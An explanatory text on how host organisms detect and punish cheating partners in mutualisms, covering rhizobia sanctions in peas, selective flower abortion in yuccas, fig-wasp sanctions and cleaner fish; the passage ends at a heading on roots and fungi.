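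When a soybean nodule breaks down, its bacteroids can return to the soil and reproduce, so a plant that starves them directly reduces their descendants. In peas and alfalfa, however, bacteroids cannot reproduce, and only the undifferentiated bacteria beside them, which never fixed nitrogen, leave descendants. Starving the bacteroids alone would save the plant some carbon but have no direct effect on which strain spreads.

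In *Failure to fix nitrogen by non-reproductive symbiotic rhizobia triggers host sanctions*, Oono, Anderson and Denison (2011) tested whether the penalty reaches the bacteria in a nodule that can still reproduce. In both species they tested, when the bacteroids in a nodule failed to fix nitrogen, the undifferentiated, reproductive bacteria beside them suffered a severe loss of fitness. These bacteria usually carry the same genes as the bacteroids that failed, so punishing them selects against those genes.

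### Strains that differ in one gene

Experiments with argon can show what happens to a nodule that stops fixing nitrogen, but testing whether a plant can keep out a non-fixing strain requires a strain that never fixes nitrogen. Several earlier studies had reported that legumes keep such strains out. Westhoek and colleagues objected that the strains in those studies also differed in many other ways. Some rhizobia swim better, stick to roots better or make antibiotics against their rivals, and any of these traits can help a strain form more nodules, regardless of how much nitrogen it fixes.

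They therefore disabled one gene, *nifH*, which is essential for nitrogen fixation, in a strain that works well with peas. The original and the mutant were isogenic, meaning genetically identical except for the trait being tested. They also gave each strain a marker gene that turned its nodules blue or magenta when stained, so they could see by eye which strain occupied each nodule across a whole root system. Then they gave peas the two strains in ratios of 1 to 10, 1 to 1 and 10 to 1, and counted the nodules after three weeks.

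If peas cannot tell the strains apart on entry, the percentage of nodules with the fixing strain should equal its percentage in the mixture. Plotting one against the other should then give a line with a slope of 1. The measured slope was 0.99 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.95 to 1.02). The plants formed about 180 nodules each, so even a modest bias against the mutant should have shown up.

Once the nodules had formed, the plants treated the strains differently. Nodules with the fixing strain had an average area of 1.20 square millimetres, while those with the mutant averaged 0.52, about 43 per cent of the size. At this age, the shoots weighed about the same whichever bacteria the plants had received, probably because pea seeds contain a large store of nitrogen. The difference between nodules therefore appeared before a lack of nitrogen had visibly slowed the plants' growth. By five weeks,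 separately grown plants with only a non-fixing strain weighed less than half as much as those with only the fixing strain.

Peas with fewer nitrogen-fixing nodules also formed more nodules in total. Westhoek and colleagues suggest that successful nodules normally inhibit the formation of new ones. A plant with poor partners therefore keeps admitting bacteria, so it has more chances of finding a good strain but also houses more of the bad one.

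They argue that sanctions are a more durable defence than exclusion. To exclude non-fixing mutants at the root's surface, a plant would need a matching change in its own genes to recognise each new kind. Sanctions respond to missing nitrogen, so they work against all such mutants, including those that have not arisen yet.

Nodule size is only an indirect measure of how many bacteria will return to the soil. Westhoek and colleagues mention an earlier study of soybeans in which an isogenic non-fixing strain was no less fit than the fixing one in nodules up to five weeks old. That result fits poorly with the halving seen in argon. Westhoek and colleagues suggest that the effects on the bacteria may appear later, and that the best test would be to grow successive generations of plants in the same soil and see how quickly the non-fixing strain disappears.

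### Punishment by comparison

In 2021, Westhoek, Laura Clark and others at Oxford tested how peas treat a strain that fixes some nitrogen. They engineered an intermediate strain by weakening the gene that switches on the other genes needed for fixation. *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* (Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues, 2026), which used the same strains, reports that the intermediate strain fixed about 30 per cent as much nitrogen as the good one. Westhoek's team gave peas two strains at a time.

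Nodules with the intermediate strain grew large and healthy when the other strain fixed no nitrogen, but stayed small and white when the other strain was the good one. Less carbon reached the small nodules even before they were visibly smaller, and they went on to fix less nitrogen than the same strain did in unpunished nodules. This is conditional sanctioning, in which the plant treats a partner according to how it compares with the others available.

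A fixed standard cannot explain why peas punished the intermediate strain only some of the time. Peas that punished every nodule below a set level would have punished this strain either never (if the level were 20 per cent of full fixation) or always (if it were 50 per cent). Clark told the University of Oxford that the team was surprised, because a plant could have supplied sugar in proportion to the nitrogen it received. The result fits models in which a host gains by cutting off a partner only if it has a better use for the resources.

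A larger pea experiment shows a similar pattern for strains that fix no nitrogen. *Managing Friends and Foes* measured more than 13,000 nodules and found that fixing nodules were only 21 per cent larger than non-fixing ones when each plant had a single strain. When plants had both strains, the fixing nodules were 35 per cent larger than on single-strain plants and the non-fixing ones were 20 per cent smaller, which made the fixing nodules about twice the size of the others.

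*Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* found that the plant compares nodules across its whole root system, including parts growing in separate pots. The mechanism could be simple. If nodules competed for a limited supply of carbon and the most active ones drew the most, an intermediate nodule would also do better beside a non-fixer than beside a good strain.

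### When do the bacteria suffer?

Four weeks after the researchers added the rhizobia in the 2021 experiment, the small, punished nodules contained about as many bacteria able to reproduce as the unpunished ones. By eight weeks, the number in the punished nodules had collapsed.

Underwood and colleagues examined what happens in between. They crushed nodules and ran the contents through a machine that counts and sizes individual cells, to distinguish the large bacteroids from the smaller undifferentiated bacteria. Combined with the earlier pea experiments, their results give the following sequence.

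| Days after inoculation | What has changed in a punished pea nodule |
|---|---|
| 16 | The nodule is smaller and rounder than an unpunished one |
| 28 | It receives less carbon and has fewer bacteroids; its undifferentiated bacteria are smaller but no fewer |
| 35 | The infected plant cells have lost their round shape and drawn back from the nodule's edge |
| 56 | The number of living bacteria has collapsed |

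The undifferentiated bacteria probably shrink because they are starving, as bacteria are known to do. The early loss of bacteroids explains why the nodule is small. Only the last of these changes clearly reduces the number of bacteria that could return to the soil.

Strains that fix no nitrogen even seem to do better at first. At four weeks, their nodules contained many more undifferentiated bacteria than nodules with the good strain, although each cell was smaller. Underwood and colleagues suggest that these bacteria may feed on dying bacteroids, or that nitrogen fixation normally limits their multiplication. An experimenter who counted bacteria at four weeks might therefore conclude that cheating benefits a strain, even though a count at eight weeks might suggest the opposite. The same delay could explain why the five-week soybean study found no penalty, though soybean nodules develop differently.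 The strength of the sanction may also depend on how long the plant lives, because a pea that died after a month would release its non-fixing bacteria before most of the damage was done.

In nodules with both a fixing and a non-fixing strain, Underwood and colleagues found that peas punish the nodule as a whole.

### Inside a punished nodule

*Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* is the most detailed study of how the plant does this. Its subject is barrel medic, which, like peas, has bacteroids that cannot reproduce. Researchers suppressed the symbiosis in three ways, then measured the small molecules and proteins in the nodules. Some plants received a *nifH* mutant, while others received normal rhizobia followed by either an argon atmosphere or a heavy dose of nitrogen fertiliser. The first two treatments left the plants short of nitrogen and the third gave them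 too much, so changes common to all three were unlikely to result merely from a shortage.

The nodules showed signs that the plant was withholding carbon. In a normal nodule, starch collects in a narrow band and disappears where nitrogen fixation begins, probably because the nodule breaks it down to feed the bacteroids. In nodules with the mutant, starch filled much of the tissue. Sucrose and similar sugars fell in all three treatments. So did succinate, one of the acids that feed bacteroids, although its fall in argon was not statistically clear. The bacteria also made more of the proteins that import sugar, possibly because they were short of food. These results agree with the lower carbon supply in peas and with another experiment, in which rhizobia engineered to glow in the presence of sucrose detected unusually little of it in non-fixing pea nodules.

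The plants also made less of what a working nodule needs. Leghaemoglobin fell, which would reduce the flow of oxygen to the bacteroids. NCR peptides, small plant proteins that help turn bacteria into bacteroids, also fell. The study lists 176 plant proteins that are more abundant in nodules than in ordinary roots but declined under the treatments. Another 117 are less abundant in nodules than in ordinary roots but increased under the treatments, including many that plants use against disease. A healthy nodule keeps these defences low because they would otherwise act against the bacteria it houses. In the punished nodules, a protein that regulates immunity also changed at a site that gives resistance to disease in another plant.

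Despite these defences, most of the bacteria were alive. The researchers concluded that the plant was mainly stopping them from growing and multiplying rather than killing them. But they checked whether the cells were alive three weeks after infection, and in peas the bacteria do not die off until between four and eight weeks. The defences might therefore kill many of them later.

The bacteria also changed, making fewer proteins for fixing nitrogen and burning organic acids and more for swimming and cell division, as if returning to life in the soil. Each partner's withdrawal could then prompt the other to withdraw further, which makes it hard to separate the punishment from its consequences. Each plant in the study had only one strain, so the results cannot show how a plant punishes one nodule while feeding its neighbour.

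It is still unclear whether legumes punish nodules mainly by limiting oxygen or carbon. In soybeans, oxygen in the nodules fell within two days with no sign of a carbon shortage, while in peas the carbon supply fell before the nodules differed in size. Legume species may differ, or oxygen may fall first and carbon later. To find out, researchers would have to restore one supply at a time to a punished nodule and see whether its bacteria recover.

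The signal that triggers this response is also unknown. Ammonia and the glutamine made from it are obvious candidates, because both depend directly on nitrogen fixation. Glutamine was low in the barrel medic nodules that fixed no nitrogen, but it was high in the fertilised plants, which also suppressed their nodules. So either the plant responds to both low and high glutamine, or fertiliser works through a different signal.

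Conditional sanctioning also requires more than one measurement, because a nodule that supplies 30 units of nitrogen prospers on one pea plant and withers on another. The 2021 team thought the plant most likely compares a local cue from each nodule with a general cue about the plant's overall nitrogen supply. Underwood and colleagues suggest that a nitrate-detecting protein could be part of the general cue, and that the enzyme SnRK1, which increases the supply of malate to bacteroids, could carry out the reward or punishment. They describe both ideas as speculation, and it remains unclear how the plant detects a single nodule's output.

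## How do yuccas and figs discard fruit that their pollinators exploit?

A yucca can drop a flower that holds a moth's eggs, even after the moth has flown away. Fig trees can do much the same to the wasps that pollinate them. In both cases, the insect's offspring depend on a part of the plant that the plant can stop feeding.

### The bargain

Nearly all yuccas, which are relatives of the agaves, rely on yucca moths for pollination. *Yuccas, Yucca Moths, and Coevolution* (Pellmyr, 2003) describes how the female moth scrapes pollen from a flower with tentacles on her mouthparts and packs it under her head. The load can reach nearly 10,000 grains and a tenth of her weight. In another flower, she cuts into the ovary, lays an egg, then climbs to the stigma, which receives pollen, and pushes some of her load inside. Her larvae eat some of the developing seeds, then leave the fruit and burrow into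 the soil.

A yucca gains seeds from the pollen its moths bring and loses seeds to their larvae, so biologists can measure many of the plant's gains and losses in seeds, as Bronstein and Ziv (1997) point out. Suppose a fruit can produce 200 seeds and each larva eats 20. With two larvae, the moth has two offspring and the plant keeps 160 seeds. Each additional egg gives the moth another offspring and takes 20 more seeds from the plant, until the tenth egg leaves the plant with none.

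Moths also tend to deliver less pollen with later eggs. In one well-studied species, *Tegeticula yuccasella*, a female almost always pollinates after laying her first egg in a flower, but becomes more likely to skip pollination after each further egg.

Now suppose the plant has two pollinated flowers, one with two eggs and one with eight, but only enough resources to grow one fruit. The first flower would yield 160 seeds and the second 40. If the plant drops the second, it gets 120 more seeds than if it dropped the first, and the eight eggs die. Shedding flowers or fruits that have too many eggs or too little pollen is called selective abortion.

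### What makes a yucca drop a flower?

In 1994, Olle Pellmyr and Chad Huth published evidence that yuccas tend to drop flowers with many moth eggs and keep those likely to produce a high proportion of intact seeds. *Presence of fruits decreases probability of retaining flowers* (Jadeja and Tenhumberg, 2018) reports that 95 per cent of the flowers that yuccas abort fall within a week of opening, while moth eggs take about 7 to 10 days to hatch. The plant therefore usually drops a flower before putting many resources into the fruit. After that week it rarely drops a fruit, however many larvae are inside, and some moths avoid losing their eggs by laying them late.

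All the eggs in a dropped flower die. Suppose a flower with no eggs has a 50 per cent chance of becoming a fruit, and each egg lowers that chance by 5 percentage points. A moth that lays ten eggs in one flower can expect no survivors. If she lays five in each of two flowers, each flower has a 25 per cent chance and she can expect 2.5 survivors. If she lays two in each of five flowers, she can expect 4. She does better by spreading her eggs out, as long as she can find enough flowers in the few days she lives as an adult.

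The amount and source of pollen also affect which fruits a yucca keeps. Huth and Pellmyr (2000) studied these effects in Adam's needle, a yucca species, in *Pollen-mediated selective abortion in yuccas and its consequences for the plant-pollinator mutualism*. Flowers that received more pollen were generally more likely to become fruit. Seeds fertilised by another plant's pollen germinated more often and grew faster than seeds fertilised by the plant's own. Yuccas can produce fruit from their own pollen, but these fruits are very likely to fall when they compete with fruits from another plant's pollen. A moth that saves effort by pollinating flowers with pollen from the same plant therefore puts her eggs at risk.

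Pellmyr suggests that this risk helped to make yucca moths such good pollinators. Related moths that lay eggs in other plants also carry pollen, but bees and flies often pollinate the same flowers, so a moth that pollinates better does little for her offspring. Yuccas turn only a small fraction of their flowers into fruit and tend to drop the poorly pollinated ones, so when moths first began laying eggs in them, a female that delivered more pollen would have saved more of her eggs. This history is inferred from living species, but if it is right, selective abortion helped to create the moths' pollination as well as to maintain it.

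### Most dropped flowers have done nothing wrong

Yuccas drop so many flowers that a fallen flower is weak evidence that the moth that visited it was exploiting the plant. James, Hoffman and colleagues (1994), in *Fruit abortion in Yucca elata and its implications for the mutualistic association*, followed 11,786 flowers on 38 flower stalks in New Mexico, and only 699 became mature fruit. Pollinating every flower on a stalk by hand did not significantly raise the proportion that matured, so a shortage of resources, rather than pollen, seemed to limit fruit production. Of 31 flowers that the team saw moths pollinate, about 28 fell.

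High egg mortality therefore does not prove that a plant is selective. Suppose a yucca has 100 flowers, half with two eggs each and half with eight, which makes 500 eggs. If it keeps ten flowers at random, it will keep about five of each kind, with 50 eggs in total, so 90 per cent of the eggs die. If it keeps ten flowers with two eggs each, only 20 eggs survive and 96 per cent die. Selectivity adds just 6 percentage points to the mortality, but it greatly changes how a moth should behave, because a flower with two eggs now has a 20 per cent chance of survival and a flower with eight has none.

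*Re-evaluating the role of selective abscission in moth/yucca mutualisms* separates these two components in *Yucca kanabensis*. Flower drop killed 95.5 per cent of the moth eggs, but egg mortality was no higher on flower stalks where moths had laid more eggs per flower. This is evidence against the idea that yuccas limit moth numbers by dropping more flowers when moths are plentiful. It is weaker evidence against selection among the flowers on one stalk, because a plant that keeps its best few flowers would drop about the same share whether the stalk held few eggs or many. Similarly, a pea's treatment of a mediocre nodule depends on its other nodules.

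A flower's position on the stalk can also affect whether the plant keeps it. The soapweed yucca opens its flowers from the bottom of the stalk up, so the lower ones may already be turning into fruit when the upper ones open. Jadeja and Tenhumberg tested whether these young fruits take resources from later flowers or whether upper flowers are less likely to be kept anyway. They removed most of the flowers from 84 stalks in Nebraska and pollinated three on each by hand. Upper flowers did about as well as lower ones when the stalk had no fruit. When it already had one to three young fruits, the plant was less likely to keep the upper flowers. A moth can therefore lose her eggs because she arrived late, even if she pollinated the flower well.

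The moths seem to respond to this danger. In another experiment, Jadeja and Tenhumberg (2017, *Phytophagous insect oviposition shifts in response to probability of flower abortion*) caged wild moths on flower stalks and filmed them at night. The moths were less likely to lay eggs in upper flowers if there were fruits below. The experiment was small, with 18 moths in the first round and 11 in the second, but the response makes sense because the moths' eggs die with the flower.

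In *Yucca elata*, moths may be less able to predict which flowers will become fruit. James and colleagues found that a stalk's fruit usually came from flowers that opened during a run of about five nights, which could fall at the beginning, middle or end of flowering. They suggest that this unpredictability protects the plant, because a moth that cannot tell which flowers will become fruit does better to spread her eggs over many flowers than to fill a few. The plant then gets fruits with few eggs in them without having to detect the ones with many.

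### Can the plant count eggs?

A yucca could respond to the number of eggs in a flower without detecting the eggs. Each time a moth inserts her egg-laying organ, she damages some of the ovules, which would become seeds, so more eggs mean more damage. Deborah Marr and Pellmyr imitated the moth with a fine insect pin and found that such damage could cause a yucca to drop a flower.

In a 2018 experiment, Jadeja and Tenhumberg used the same method on the soapweed yucca, making 0, 6 or 24 punctures per flower. Twenty-four is close to the most they had seen one female make in a flower at the site. The punctures had no detectable effect on which flowers the plants kept, even though they were deep enough to reach the ovules.

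This result is inconclusive because each stalk had only three test flowers, all well pollinated and all with the same number of punctures. If yuccas drop their worst flowers, these plants had little need to choose between flowers and no difference in punctures to guide the choice. Unlike a moth, a pin also leaves no egg or fluid behind. A better test would put lightly and heavily punctured flowers on the same stalk, with too few resources for all of them. Species may also differ in which cue they use, if any.

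Other things besides flower dropping also limit seed loss. On average, between 37.5 and 45 per cent of attempts to lay an egg fail. Females of *T. yuccasella* also mark a flower with a scent when they lay in it, and a second female lays about half as many eggs there as the first. Inside the fruit, infertile seeds may shield fertile ones from the larvae, as Bronstein and Ziv note. A yucca that kept out larvae altogether would be cheating its moths. In 1998, Bao and Addicott suspected this of some banana yuccas whose fruits showed no larval damage, but when Pellmyr reviewed the evidence, nobody had shown how the plants might do it.

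It is hard to say how much selective abortion contributes to enforcing cooperation in yuccas. There is good evidence that some species favour flowers with fewer eggs and better pollen. But moths are hard to follow in flight, so nobody has measured a female's success over her whole life, and we don't know how much she loses in total by overloading her flowers with eggs.

### Fig wasps without pollen

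Fig trees allow a cleaner experiment, because a wasp usually enters one fig and dies there. A fig is a hollow structure lined with hundreds of tiny flowers. One or more female wasps crawl in, pollinate the flowers and lay eggs in some of them. A flower can produce either a seed or a wasp, so the tree loses one seed for each egg. But the tree needs some wasps, because the wasps' daughters carry its pollen to other trees.

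Wasps often bring more than enough eggs to use up all of a fig's flowers. In *A Role for Parasites in Stabilising the Fig-Pollinator Mutualism*, Dunn, Segar and colleagues (2008) report that figs of an Australian species, *Ficus rubiginosa*, contain about 373 flowers that could become seeds. An average of 2.6 wasps enter each fig with about 232 eggs apiece, or roughly 600 in total. The researchers found that seeds survive partly because parasitic wasps attack from outside the fig and kill pollinator larvae near its wall. The risk to larvae fell from 80 per cent beside the wall to zero near the centre, so pollinators benefit from laying in the inner flowers first, and many die before they reach the outer ones.

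Experiments on abortion in figs have mostly addressed another form of exploitation, in which a wasp lays eggs but brings no pollen. Jandér and Herre (2010), in *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, compared six fig species in Panama. In four of them, the wasp pollinates actively by gathering pollen, storing it in pockets on her body and spreading it with her front legs. The other two are pollinated passively. They produce so much pollen that it covers the wasp as she leaves, and she delivers it without any special behaviour.

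To produce wasps without pollen, Jandér and Herre opened nearly ripe figs while the female wasps were still in the flowers where they had developed, and removed the male flowers. They put one wasp, with or without pollen, into each of many figs on wild trees, and covered the branches with mesh to keep other wasps out. Later they counted how many figs the trees had dropped and how many young wasps emerged from the rest. They found no evidence that the treatment reduced the number of eggs a wasp could lay.

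They calculated the strength of the sanction as

1 − (relative chance that the fig matures × relative number of offspring if it does)

In *Ficus citrifolia*, a fig whose wasp brought no pollen was only 2.8 per cent as likely to mature as one whose wasp did, and the figs that matured produced 4.9 per cent as many young wasps. A wasp without pollen therefore had about 0.14 per cent as many offspring as a pollinator, a sanction of 0.999. In *Ficus popenoei*, the figures were 78 and 88 per cent, so a wasp without pollen still had about two-thirds as many offspring as a pollinator.

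Jandér and Herre also examined more than 13,000 wild wasps under a microscope to see how many naturally lacked pollen. In the actively pollinated species, they also counted the wasps in each fig, because a wasp without pollen might benefit from the pollen of another wasp in the same fig.

| Fig species | Pollination | Strength of sanction | Wild wasps without pollen | Wasps alone in their fig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
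| *F. citrifolia* | Active | 0.999 | 0.3% | 52% |
| *F. nymphaeifolia* | Active | 0.84 | 0.3% | 24% |
| *F. obtusifolia* | Active | 0.56 | 1.0% | 71% |
| *F. popenoei* | Active | 0.33 | 5.0% | 7% |
| *F. insipida* and *F. maxima* | Passive | None found | 0% | Not measured |

Among the four actively pollinated species, wasps without pollen were rarer where sanctions were stronger. The correlation was nearly perfect, even when Jandér and Herre controlled for how closely the wasps were related. But it covers only four species, and *F. popenoei* differs greatly from the other three. The direction of the correlation does count against the idea that common cheats simply caused trees to evolve stronger sanctions, because sanctions would then be strongest where such wasps are most common.

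The two passively pollinated species had no sanctions, and all their wasps carried pollen. This fits the idea that hosts keep up sanctions only where partners can cheat, since these wasps can hardly avoid carrying pollen. The trees have to make far more pollen for this to work. However, both species belong to the same old branch of the fig family tree, so they may count as only one piece of evidence.

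It is unclear whether the wild wasps without pollen are cheats in the sense used here, because nobody knows whether they inherit the trait or benefit from it. A wasp that skips pollination might save time, but pollinating takes only 2 to 5 per cent of her time in a fig. She would also avoid collecting pollen and carrying its weight in flight.

### When two wasps share a fig

A tree that drops a fig kills the offspring of every wasp that laid eggs in it. If the tree instead feeds the fig poorly, the loss might fall on all the larvae or only on those in unpollinated flowers. Jandér, Herre and Simms (*Precision of host sanctions in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, 2012) tested this by putting two wasps into each fig of *F. nymphaeifolia*. Some figs received two wasps with pollen, some two without, and some one of each. They then used DNA to identify the mothers of the young wasps in 28 of the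 mixed figs.

The trees in the experiment responded to each fig as a whole, so a wasp without pollen could escape punishment by sharing a fig with a pollinator. If the trees had punished individual flowers, she should have had fewer or smaller offspring than her companion. On both trees, she produced about half of the young wasps or more, and hers were not significantly smaller. She also had many more offspring than she would have had beside another wasp without pollen.

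The equal numbers also suggest that the tree sends fewer resources to a whole fig when it has little or no pollination. If the penalty arose simply because larvae grow better in fertilised flowers, which contain more nourishing tissue, as had been suggested, the pollinator's larvae should have done better even within a mixed fig. It is less clear how finely the tree adjusts its response. In the larger of the two samples, one pollinator seemed to be enough to avoid the penalty, but in the smaller one, a pollinator did better if her companion had also brought pollen.

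A weak sanction can almost disappear when wasps share a fig. Cheats are deterred, as above, when qs > c, where q is the chance of detection, s is the loss if detected and c is what a cheat saves. Suppose a wasp without pollen suffers the full penalty when alone and none when she shares a fig. In *F. popenoei*, q is then 0.07 and s is 0.33, so she loses only about 2 per cent of her offspring on average, which is no more than she might gain from the time saved. She would lose about 52 per cent in *F. citrifolia*, 40 per cent in *F. obtusifolia* and 20 per cent in *F. nymphaeifolia*. This rough calculation could explain why wasps without pollen are so much more common in *F. popenoei*, though it does not correctly rank the other three species by how common such wasps are.

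This protection also weakens as more wasps lack pollen. If 5 per cent of wasps lack pollen and two enter each fig, a wasp without pollen has a 5 per cent chance that her companion lacks it too. If half of all wasps lack pollen, her chance is 50 per cent. Jandér and colleagues suggest that free riders might therefore spread until the growing risk of punishment cancels out the benefit of not carrying pollen. Some free riders would then remain in the population permanently without destroying the mutualism.

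### Figs that punish differently, or not at all

Fig trees can punish wasps without dropping any figs, because fewer wasp offspring develop in the figs that mature. This reduction accounted for about half of the penalty in the Panamanian species and for 93 per cent of it in eight tested species from Africa, Asia and Australia.

In *Ficus racemosa*, the penalty for wasps that bring no pollen depends on how many enter the fig. Sun and Wang (2019), in *Foundress numbers and the timing of selective events*, put between one and nine wasps into figs in southern China. The trees dropped similar proportions of figs whether or not the wasps carried pollen, and dropped almost none when many wasps had entered. Egg-laying seemed to stimulate the figs to develop. The penalty came later, when fewer larvae survived to adulthood in figs that several wasps had entered, all without pollen. The larvae of a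 lone wasp without pollen did not suffer this extra mortality. In figs with nine wasps, larval survival rose with the number of wasps that had brought pollen.

*Discriminative host sanctions in a fig-wasp mutualism* (2014) concluded instead that abortion in the same species depends on both the number of wasps and the presence of pollen. It also found that the losses inside figs without pollen fell mainly on daughters. Losing daughters is especially harmful to the mother because they are the offspring that fly off to find new figs.

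Cheating has gone much further in *Ficus microcarpa*, which hosts both its pollinator and a closely related wasp that does not pollinate. *Fig abscission as a defense mechanism of Ficus trees against parasitism* reports that the non-pollinating wasp's presence does not cause the tree to drop more figs. According to Zhang (2021), in *Effective “host sanctions” make fig wasp cheating rare*, researchers in China, Panama and Sweden concluded that a lack of sanctions in the local trees had favoured the loss of the body parts and behaviours wasps need to pollinate.

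Jandér and Herre had predicted weak sanctions in two other fig species that house non-pollinating relatives of pollinators, so *F. microcarpa* fits their account. However, they cite an earlier experiment on *F. microcarpa* in which wasps without pollen had about half as many offspring as pollinators. It used only 23 figs, and its result was not statistically clear. The result may have been due to chance, or trees in different places may differ in how strongly they sanction wasps.

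### An insect that stops the fruit from falling

Leafflower trees, which grow in Asia and the Pacific, are like yuccas in that moths pollinate their flowers and lay eggs in them. In 2010, Goto and colleagues reported that these trees also selectively abort flowers that their moths have overexploited. Several moths commonly lay eggs in one flower, so the number of eggs varies between flowers, which gives the tree a basis for selecting among them. Leafflowers and yuccas belong to very different plant families, which suggests that selective abortion has come to protect this kind of mutualism more than once.

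*Rheum nobile*, a giant rhubarb that grows above 4,000 metres in the Himalayas, instead tends to keep the fruits its pollinator exploits. The pollinator is a small fly that lays a single egg in a flower, and the larva eats the fruit's only seed. *Oviposition by mutualistic seed-consuming pollinators reduces fruit abortion* (Song, Stöcklin and colleagues, 2016) found that fruits with a fly's egg were much less likely to fall than fruits without one, and that they grew larger. The plant gets no seed from these fruits, so it would seem to gain by dropping them and feeding others.

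Song and colleagues found no sign that the flies simply chose the flowers with the best prospects. Flowers with and without eggs did not differ in any of the six traits they measured, such as ovary size, and neither a flower's position nor when it opened predicted whether its fruit would fall. Better pollination was not the reason either, because flies that only fed on pollen left about as many grains on the stigma as flies that also laid an egg.

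The flowers with eggs did contain more auxin, a plant hormone that promotes growth and can draw resources towards the tissue that contains it. The difference began long before the larvae hatched and lasted about a month. Song and colleagues therefore think that the female fly changes the plant's hormones when she lays her egg, which would give the insect some control over the response that yuccas use against their moths. They did not test whether auxin alone keeps a fruit from falling, which could be done by adding it to flowers without eggs. They also do not know whether the fly injects the hormone or makes the plant produce more.

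## How do fish, fungi and insect colonies deal with cheats?

A yucca can punish its moths because their eggs cannot leave the flower. A reef fish cannot keep its cleaner from leaving, so the cleaner can take a bite and swim off. Plants and the fungi in their roots each supply something the other needs, so either can give less to a partner that cheats. In a honeybee colony, some workers cheat by laying eggs, and other workers stop them.

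### Cleaner fish

The cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus* waits for clients at a fixed spot on the reef, called a cleaning station, and interacts with them more than 2,000 times a day. It eats their parasites but prefers the mucus that protects their skin. Clients jolt when a cleaner bites them, so divers can estimate how often it cheats by counting jolts.

In 2002, Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter reported from the field that client fish with access to only one cleaning station usually chase a cleaner that bites them, while clients that range over several stations usually swim away and visit a different cleaner next time. Most clients are not predators, so they cannot punish a bite by eating the cleaner. Cleaners rarely bite predatory clients.

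Bshary and Grutter (2005), in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, then tested whether these responses change what a cleaner eats. They caught 24 cleaners on the Great Barrier Reef and fed them from plastic plates that stood in for clients. Each plate held seven pieces of prawn, which represented mucus, and seven pieces of a prawn and fish-flake mixture, which the cleaners liked less and which represented parasites. The researchers counted only the first seven pieces each cleaner ate, so a fish could eat nothing but prawn. At first, 91 per cent of those pieces were prawn.

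The researchers then trained the cleaners in three groups of eight. The first group could eat whatever it liked. When a fish in the second group ate prawn, the researchers pulled the plate away, as if the client had fled. When a fish in the third group ate prawn, they used a lever to chase it around the tank with the plate for a second or two. Eating flakes had no bad consequences in any group. After six training sessions, each fish fed from a plate that did not react. The fish that had always eaten freely now ate only prawn, while both other groups ate significantly less prawn than at the start.

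This is good evidence that cleaners learn to eat against their preference. It is weaker evidence for the effect of chasing alone, because the researchers also removed the chasing plate after the second piece of prawn, so fish in that group may have been responding partly to the lost meal. The plates also reacted to every piece of prawn in training, while real clients are less consistent. Surgeonfish, for instance, are less likely to respond aggressively to a bite when they carry many parasites.

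### Why it helps to meet again

Neither response recovers the mucus the client has lost. A chase benefits the client only if the cleaner treats it better afterwards, which is possible because cleaners can recognise individual clients. A client with only one cleaning station nearby will also have to deal with the same cleaner again.

Future visits matter to the cleaner too. Suppose a bite of mucus is worth as much as three parasites. If the client leaves early with two parasites uneaten, the cleaner still gains the equivalent of one parasite. If the client also takes its next visit elsewhere, and that visit would have been worth ten parasites, the cleaner has a net loss of nine. But the client can avoid a bad cleaner, or return to a good one, only if it knows where to find them.

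A related species, *Labroides bicolor*, roams over much larger areas. In Oates, Manica and Bshary's *Roving and Service Quality in the Cleaner Wrasse Labroides bicolor* (2010), divers followed seven of these fish and ten *L. dimidiatus* in French Polynesia for four hours each. Clients jolted more often when the cleaner had a larger range. Once the researchers accounted for range, the cleaner's species made no significant difference. This fits the idea that clients lose control over a cleaner when they cannot count on meeting it again or avoiding it. But *L. bicolor* with larger ranges also started more of the interactions, so their clients had less say over when to be cleaned, which could also have led to more cheating.

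A cleaner can have reason to limit its cheating even if it will never meet the client again. Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, modelled a single visit in which the client can leave at any moment. A client with need k gains k − t from further cleaning at time t. This gain falls during the visit because the client has fewer parasites left. The client leaves once the cleaner's rate of cheating exceeds the gain. If k is 0.5, it tolerates a cheating rate of up to 0.4 at time 0.1, but only up to 0.1 at time 0.4. The cleaner does not know k, and in most versions of the model it does best to cheat less and less as the visit goes on.

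In visits where a client jolted at least twice, the time between the first and second jolts was longer than the time before the first, by about 38 per cent in *L. dimidiatus* and about 88 per cent in *L. bicolor*. In the laboratory, Pessina and colleagues removed a plate half the time when a fish ate prawn. Fish of both species ate more flakes between their first and second pieces of prawn than before the first. The threat of losing the current client is therefore enough to produce some cooperation, and the prospect of future visits can add to it.

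The threat doesn't always work. *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* found that well-fed cleaners cooperated more with real clients, although they needed them less. In tests with plates, well-fed cleaners ate more flakes only when the temptation of the preferred food was low. When it was high, they cheated, which fits the earlier condition qs > c, since temptation raises c.

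### Males that punish females

Cleaner fish often work in pairs, a large male with a smaller female. If the female bites the client fish and it leaves, the male loses his meal too. Males often respond by chasing the female, even though the client is the main victim.

Raihani, Grutter and Bshary, in *Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish* (2010), tested what a male gains by chasing a female that cheats. They offered eight pairs a plate with prawn and flakes and took it away as soon as either fish ate prawn. Males chased females more often when the female had ended the meal. When the plate came back a minute later, females that had been chased were less likely to eat prawn and ate more flakes for each piece of prawn, and the males got more food. When a partition prevented chasing, the females cheated as much as before and the males got no extra food.

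The male puts effort into the chase but gets a better meal in return, so we need not assume he acts for the client's sake, though the client also benefits. Eight pairs is a small sample, but the partition makes it unlikely that females just improve on a second try.

Aggression may also explain an odd result in Raihani, Grutter and Bshary (2012), *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males*. Females ate more against their preference beside an unfamiliar male than beside their usual partner, and males were more aggressive to unfamiliar females. It is less clear what prompts males to punish. In *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, males punished cheating females whether or not they could see the females feeding, so they may respond to how a female behaves after she has cheated.

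### Roots and fungi

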